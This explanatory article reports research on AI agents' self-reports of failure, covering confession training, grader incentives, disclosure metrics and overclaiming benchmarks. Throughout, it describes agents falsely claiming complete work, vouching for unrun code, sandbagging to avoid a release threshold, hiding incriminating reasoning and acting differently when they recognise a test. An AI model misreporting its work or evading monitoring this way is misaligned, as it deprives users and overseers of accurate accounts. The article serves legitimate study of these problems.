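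The result is encouraging, but the researchers didn't repeat the training without rewarding confessions, and a model might keep admitting its tricks when asked directly even if nobody had trained it to. Miscounted words are also among the easiest things to confess, since anyone can check the count once the model points out the problem.

In other tests, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. The main change was that the model more often said plainly that it had broken an instruction, where it had previously said it was unsure. Confessions got worse in one test, where the model was told it would not be released if it scored above 50 percent. It admitted giving wrong answers but often left out that it had done so to stay under the limit, so the answers could have passed for honest mistakes.

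Confessions are also limited in what they cover. They address instructions the model should have followed, so they may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The reasoning the model writes before it answers could reveal such a problem. OpenAI also describes the work as a small proof of concept. It found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, and no reward can make a model report a failure it hasn't detected.

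### More honest or more thorough

Confessions are one of several kinds of self-report training. Another, self-report fine-tuning, teaches a model to admit factual mistakes in answers to simple questions. According to *Split Personality Training*, models trained this way also admitted to hidden goals that researchers had given them. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to be more honest in ordinary conversation, which also improved their self-reports.

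One of the Anthropic researchers concludes from these projects that training on honest self-reports works, and carries over to new situations, if the model would otherwise have lied in training. In Anthropic's experiments, this training raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 percent across five kinds of test, three of which used models trained to lie. But if you reward a model for truthful answers it was already giving, you shouldn't expect it to become more honest elsewhere.

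This makes OpenAI's results harder to interpret. GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well before any confession training, and its developers found no deliberate omissions in the confessions they examined from before or after training. If the model wasn't lying in its confessions, training can't have made it stop. Training may have made it more thorough instead. In the terms used for hospital reports, it may have raised the share of failures the model notices, not its willingness to disclose them.

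The developers have a partial answer. The tests used a separate grader that checked for one specific kind of misbehavior, so the model can't have improved just by learning what the training grader rewarded. But the training grader seemed to score long confessions higher, and a longer list of possible faults is more likely to include the real one. It would also include more faults that didn't happen, and false confessions did rise slightly in some tests.

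Thoroughness is still valuable, and a user who wants to know whether the software works may not care whether the model became more thorough or more honest. The difference matters when a model has an incentive to hide something. To test whether confession training helps in that case, researchers would have to start with a model that gives dishonest confessions and see whether training corrects them.

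Anthropic's attempts to create a separate honest channel have been disappointing. The researchers set aside a marked part of the output and rewarded the model only for telling the truth there. This worked no better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it for an honest answer. The model also lied in the marked part about whatever it had learned to lie about in conversation. This is evidence against the hope that removing penalties from a channel is enough to make a model candid in it, although OpenAI's training was different enough that it might succeed where Anthropic's didn't.

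### Biased judges

A grader that makes random mistakes slows training down, but honesty still earns more reward on average. A biased grader is worse, because if it consistently accepts a certain kind of false confession, the model will learn to produce that kind.

Suppose an agent has tampered with a measurement in a way that is hard to spot. If it confesses only to a few small faults, the grader notices the omission one time in 200. If it explains the tampering, the grader misunderstands the explanation and marks it as inaccurate one time in 20. Leaving the tampering out is rejected less often than confessing to it, so training favors leaving it out, even if the model doesn't plan to deceive.

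The 10 and 50 percent example avoids this problem by assuming that the grader catches half of the false confessions. That may be realistic for a rigged test, where the evidence is in the code, but it is less realistic for work that people find hard to judge, such as a research summary that leaves out inconvenient results. Confessions could then be most reliable for problems that are easy to find without them.

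OpenAI's researchers are looking at graders that have more computing time than the model, and at heavy penalties for failing to report any tampering. Developers could also plant faults and reward the model for reporting them, so that the grader knows the right answer in advance. An agent trained this way might not report faults that nobody planted, particularly if it can recognize the planted ones.

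## How to grade and read an agent's failure reports

A developer who rewards an agent for admitting failures can't tell whether the training worked just by counting its failure reports. The count depends on both how often the agent fails and how many of those failures it discloses, as it does for error reports on a hospital ward. Ranking agents by their number of reports therefore doesn't show which one fails least or which is most candid.

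It is better to measure four things separately:

- The true failure rate is the share of tasks at which the agent fails, whether or not it reports them.
- The disclosure rate is the share of those failures that it reports.
- The false confession rate is the share of its successes that it reports as failures.
- The severity of undisclosed failures is the harm they do, for example in hours of repair work.

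Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 programming tasks.

| Agent (invented figures) | Failures | Failures disclosed | False confessions | All failure reports | Failures not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 18 | 108 | 10 |
| B | 300 | 60 | 7 | 67 | 240 |

Agent A files many more failure reports than agent B, but it fails a third as often and discloses 90 percent of its failures, compared with B's 20 percent. A user can also judge from these figures how far to believe each agent's claims of success. A claims success on 892 tasks and is wrong on 10 of them, roughly one in 90, while B claims success on 933 and is wrong on 240, more than one in four.

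Severity could still reverse the ranking. If each undisclosed failure takes two hours to repair, A's take 20 hours in total and B's take 480. But if A's ten failures are deleted customer records that take 60 hours each to restore, A's repairs would total 600 hours, making A the worse agent to use despite its high disclosure rate.

### Fifteen reports and fourteen

Counts can mislead in the same way with real agents. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI models write code to control a simulated two-armed robot. Each agent made three attempts at each of 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or passing them from one arm to the other. The agent could end an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded. A hidden program then checked the result without showing the agent its verdict.

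The table compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts, out of 75 | 20 | 38 |
| Failures reported as failures | 14 | 14 |
| Failures claimed as successes | 3 | 13 |
| Failures with no claim either way | 3 | 11 |
| Successes reported as failures | 1 | 0 |

Astra failed about half as often as Opus and disclosed 70 percent of its failures, compared with 37 percent for Opus. These differences nearly cancel out in the number of failure reports, 15 from Astra and 14 from Opus, so anyone who looked only at the reports would think the two were about equal.

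The missing claims all came from attempts that ran out of time or tool calls before the agent could give its verdict. Without them, Astra disclosed 14 of 17 failures (82 percent) and Opus 14 of 27 (52 percent). The figures that include the missing claims are more useful to someone who needs a warning, while the figures without them are more useful to someone who wants to know whether the agent's statements are true. The gap between the models could also be partly due to chance, since the numbers are small, and the two models ran on different control software.

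### What an honest report has to earn

A developer can work out roughly how much reward an honest failure report needs. Suppose that an agent has failed and knows it. If the grader believes a claim of success, the agent earns 1. If it honestly reports the failure, it earns *c*. The grader catches a false claim with probability *q*, and the agent then earns −*p*. On average, a false claim earns

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−*p*) = 1 − *q*(1 + *p*)

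so honesty pays when

*c* > 1 − *q*(1 + *p*)

Suppose a false claim earns 1 if the grader misses it and loses 1 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches 30 percent of false claims, a false claim earns 0.4 on average, so an honest report must earn more than 0.4 to be the better choice. If an honest report earns nothing, the penalty for a caught false claim must be more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

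Graders miss false claims partly because they reduce everything about an answer to a single score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flawed grader that assigns the same score to a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument, which usually takes less work to produce.

Setting *c* close to 1 means that honesty almost always scores better than hiding a failure, but it leaves the agent little to gain by doing the task. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time when it tries and reports honestly when it fails. With *c* at 0.4, trying scores 0.7 on average and giving up at once scores 0.4. With *c* at 0.95, trying scores 0.975 and giving up scores 0.95. If the developer also subtracts 0.05 for the computing time spent trying, an agent with *c* at 0.95 scores best by doing nothing and truthfully reporting that it did nothing.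 People in Edmondson's comfort zone likewise have little to gain by doing the work.

Agents are also often unsure whether they have failed. If *f* is the probability of failure given what the agent knows, claiming success earns 1 − *fq*(1 + *p*) on average. If the grader pays *c* for any failure report, true or not, then reporting failure is the better choice when

*f* > (1 − *c*) / (*q*(1 + *p*))

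The table uses the same grader, with *q* at 0.3 and *p* at 1.

| Reward for reporting failure (*c*) | Reporting failure scores better if its probability is above | Extra reward for a true success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 percent | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 50 percent | 0.3 |
| 0.94 | 10 percent | 0.06 |

If the reward for reporting a failure is just above 0.4, the agent therefore gains from honesty only when it is almost certain that it failed. To get reports of probable failures too, the developer has to raise that reward, which gives the agent less reason to succeed.

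Better checking eases this conflict. If the grader catches 90 percent of false claims, a reward of 0.1 is enough to make reporting failure worthwhile whenever failure is more likely than not. A true success still earns 0.9 more than a report of failure.

Raising the penalty to 5 would have the same effect without better checking, but only if the grader never mistakes a true claim for a false one. If it wrongly penalizes 10 percent of true successes, a true success scores 0.4 on average with a penalty of 5. With a penalty of 10, it scores −0.1 on average, and an agent that knows it has succeeded would score better by falsely reporting failure.

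The grader is also more likely to catch false claims about some kinds of failure than others. With a reward of 0.7 for honest reports and a penalty of 1, honesty earns a higher expected reward than a false claim only when the grader would catch the failure more than 15 percent of the time. The chance is well above that for a program that crashes on launch, but may be below it for one that slightly miscalculates interest. An agent trained this way could have a very high disclosure rate and still conceal the failures that people most need to hear about.

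The condition describes which behavior training favors, but doesn't guarantee that a particular model will learn it. Earlier training can also affect the outcome when the rewards are close to the threshold, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments.

### Tests with known answers

All four measures require someone to know which tasks the agent really failed. Hospitals can find this out only through expensive audits that still miss some errors, but developers can design tasks so that they know the answer in advance.

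One way to grade an agent's failure reports is to give it an impossible task. The researcher removes a file the agent needs, or disables a tool, so any claim of success is false and nobody has to judge the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, describes a simple version. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, along with a search tool that doesn't work, and counts how often the final message leaves out that the tool didn't work.

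An agent that reported failure on every task would get a perfect score on this test. The researcher should therefore include solvable versions of the same tasks and count how often the agent falsely reports failure on them.

Researchers can instead plant defects in a task that the agent can complete. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, including a billing program and a set of mathematical proofs. They hid one to four defects in each collection and recorded which lines an agent would have to read to find each one. Before the test, they checked that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and stopped reporting it once they removed it.

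They also compared what the agents claimed to have read with a record of their actions. They counted a file as read if the agent's tools had returned even one line that appeared in no other file. This is very lenient, since an agent could get credit for a 500-line file after seeing one line. But if an agent claims to have reviewed every file and never opened six of them, the claim is false, however good the review is.

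A grader who checks only whether the task succeeded would miss some false statements. An agent can complete a task and still misdescribe what it saw, what its files contain or why its solution works, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out. If it fixes a bug but falsely claims to have run tests, the user may skip testing that the program still needs.

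### Measured rates of false claims

Smyth's team tested 12 models in five review scenarios, in 1,140 runs. The agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9 percent of runs, even though all the files were small enough for the models to read. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. The researchers call both kinds misleading, and together they make up about 80 percent of the incomplete reviews.

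The table shows results for four of the models, with 100 runs each. Anthropic makes Claude Fable 5, SpaceXAI makes Grok 4.6 and OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Falsely claimed complete | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 24% |
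| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 5% |

Grok admitted more gaps than Fable, but only because it left more reviews incomplete. Their disclosure rates were almost identical.

Fable made explicit false claims in 74 percent of its incomplete reviews and Grok in 10 percent, but Grok usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. The ranking depends heavily on whether this silence counts as a false claim. In this test it seems reasonable to treat silence as a failure to disclose, because the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews.

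Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77 percent, partly because many of these admissions came in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. A grader who counted only defects found would therefore have ranked these agents last, even though they had told their users that something might be missing. Of about 1,700 missed defects, 58 percent were in incomplete reviews where the agent gave no such warning.

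A change that leads agents to complete more of their work can also make their reports on incomplete work misleading more often. In another experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are additional agents that do parts of the job for the main one. Requiring subagents made complete reviews more common. But among the Claude models' remaining incomplete reviews, a larger share was misleading, and for the GPT models the share didn't clearly fall. Perhaps an agent that delegates the reading is less aware of what nobody read. According to the researchers, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

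The overall rates probably overstate how often agents mislead people in everyday work. Simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the researchers made the scenarios larger and more complicated. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could make the comparison unfair to Anthropic's models. Another Claude model judged whether each report admitted the gap, but the action record determined which files an agent had read.

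OpenAI has tried to fix this problem through training. According to Smyth, the company blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful, and then rewarded models in training for honestly admitting they couldn't do impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models in this study came out later, yet 94 percent of their incomplete reviews were misleading. This suggests that honesty about impossible tasks doesn't carry over well to tedious ones, but outsiders can't tell how much of that training the newer models had.

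*AgentSWE* (2026) examined reports by coding agents whose job was to build or improve other agents. Nine of the reports made claims that the records of the coding agents' work didn't support, and all nine claimed that something was complete. In four of them, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. Another came from a small model, Qwen3.6, which described its web-research agent as complete and validated, with all its citations working. One round earlier, a judge had told the model that none of the citations matched.

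OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra look better. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tempt models to be dishonest, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. Sol also failed to mention the broken search tool about ten times as often. These ratios show a large improvement on these tests, but a ratio of four could mean a drop from 40 to 10 percent or from 4 to 1 percent. OpenAI warns that the rates won't match those in normal use. It ran both tests without the instructions against deception that it normally gives its models, so the results may be worse than what customers see.

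OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. This measure is broader than a rate of false success claims because the flags also cover actions such as using access without permission. The full system card explains that OpenAI assigned the flags by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior that has become harder to see, just as a ward's error reports can fall when staff become more secretive.

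| Who measured | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete file reviews that hid the gap, 12 models | 80% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Failed robot attempts claimed as successes, GPT-6 Astra | 15% |
| Lyu and colleagues | The same, Claude Opus 5 | 34% |
| *AgentSWE* | Reports that the record didn't support | 9, all claiming completion |
| OpenAI | Misrepresented coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol compared with GPT-6 Astra | About 4 to 1 |

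These results can't be combined into a single rate. A robot that drops a block usually leaves visible evidence, and the agent has to answer yes or no, whereas an agent that skips a file can leave that out of its report. Astra's 15 percent and Grok's 76 percent don't show which model is more candid, because the models did different tasks and the researchers counted different things as dishonest.

### Agents that recognize a test

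Nurses may take more care when an observer is watching, and an agent that recognizes a test may report more honestly than it would in ordinary use. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that mentions of being evaluated appeared much more often in Astra's chain of thought than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's better scores on OpenAI's deception tests could therefore come partly from recognizing the tests. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as one limitation of its alignment results.

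Smyth's team used ordinary-sounding requests and the same software that customers use, to make agents less likely to suspect a test. They argue that if agents make more false claims when they think nobody is watching, the measured rates are too low. The rates could also be too high, because an agent that suspects a test may try harder to look successful. In either case, an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened has made a false statement, but it is uncertain how often this happens outside the tests.

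To estimate how often agents disclose failures in real work, developers could draw a random sample of tasks and compare the agents' reports with the records of what they did. Smyth's paper cites a study of 20,574 real coding sessions in which Tang's team found that inaccurate self-reports made up about 23 percent of the episodes of misbehavior. The problem therefore occurs outside tests, but the 23 percent is a share of misbehavior, not of failures, so it can't be converted into a disclosure rate. Real sessions also lack planted faults, and reviewers will overlook some failures that the agents concealed.

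### Too many confessions

If developers reward failure reports, they may get too many, including false ones. So far, false confessions seem to be much rarer than false claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, agents admitted failure or partial completion in 21 reports, and the record contradicted none of them. In the robot tasks, Astra wrongly reported failure on one of its 55 successes, and Opus did so on none of its 37. Barak and colleagues found that even before confession training, a model that hadn't misbehaved usually said so or didn't mention the matter.

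These agents may be restrained partly because nobody had rewarded them much for reporting failure. Bottman and Oblomkov's small models, which received a very large reward for finding bugs, rejected about half of the correct programs.

Even a low rate of false confessions becomes a problem when real failures are rare. Suppose agent A improves until it fails at only 20 of 1,000 tasks, but still discloses 90 percent of its failures and falsely confesses on 2 percent of its successes. It will report 18 real failures and about 20 failures that didn't happen. Someone who checks ten reports and finds no real failure behind six of them may stop checking.

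An agent can also protect itself by being vague. If it ends every message with "some parts may not work as expected", it has technically disclosed every failure without helping anyone find one. Graders should therefore give credit only if the report names the actual fault. The OpenAI researchers sort confessions in roughly this way, separating those that identify an instruction the model broke from those that mention the behavior elsewhere, express uncertainty about it, leave it out or deny it.

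### Asking an agent what it would do

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gives good reason not to rely on an agent's own estimate of how often it hides its failures, even though asking for one is much easier than testing the agent. The researchers used nine evaluations to measure how often models behaved in certain ways. One measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, in each of many academic subjects. The researchers then asked the models to predict these rates and calculated how well the predictions matched the behavior.

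| What researchers asked for | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| A prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| A prediction about itself, given the exact test questions | .24 |
| A prediction about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | .28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, given the same questions | .35 |

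A model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI agents in general. The models seem to describe how they think an AI assistant behaves, with little specific knowledge of themselves. The last figure overstates how well informed other models are, because averaging several predictions cancels out some of their errors.

The models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. They predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in when a user disagreed with it, on any subject.

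Blandfort and Pawar's results show that an agent's promise to disclose its failures is poor evidence that it will. They don't show that agents can't report accurately on a finished task, because by then the agent has done the work and can usually consult the record of it. The false claims that Smyth's team found, for instance, contradicted information the agents already had.

It is less clear whether an agent has any information about its finished work that another reader of the record would miss. Barak and colleagues note that a model writing a confession can draw on the internal activity behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They hope to test whether models confess more accurately about their own work than about another model's. Developers could run a similar check by giving a second model the complete record and asking it to list the failures. If it finds just as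 many, they may as well use its list, since it has no reward to lose by reporting the first agent's mistakes.
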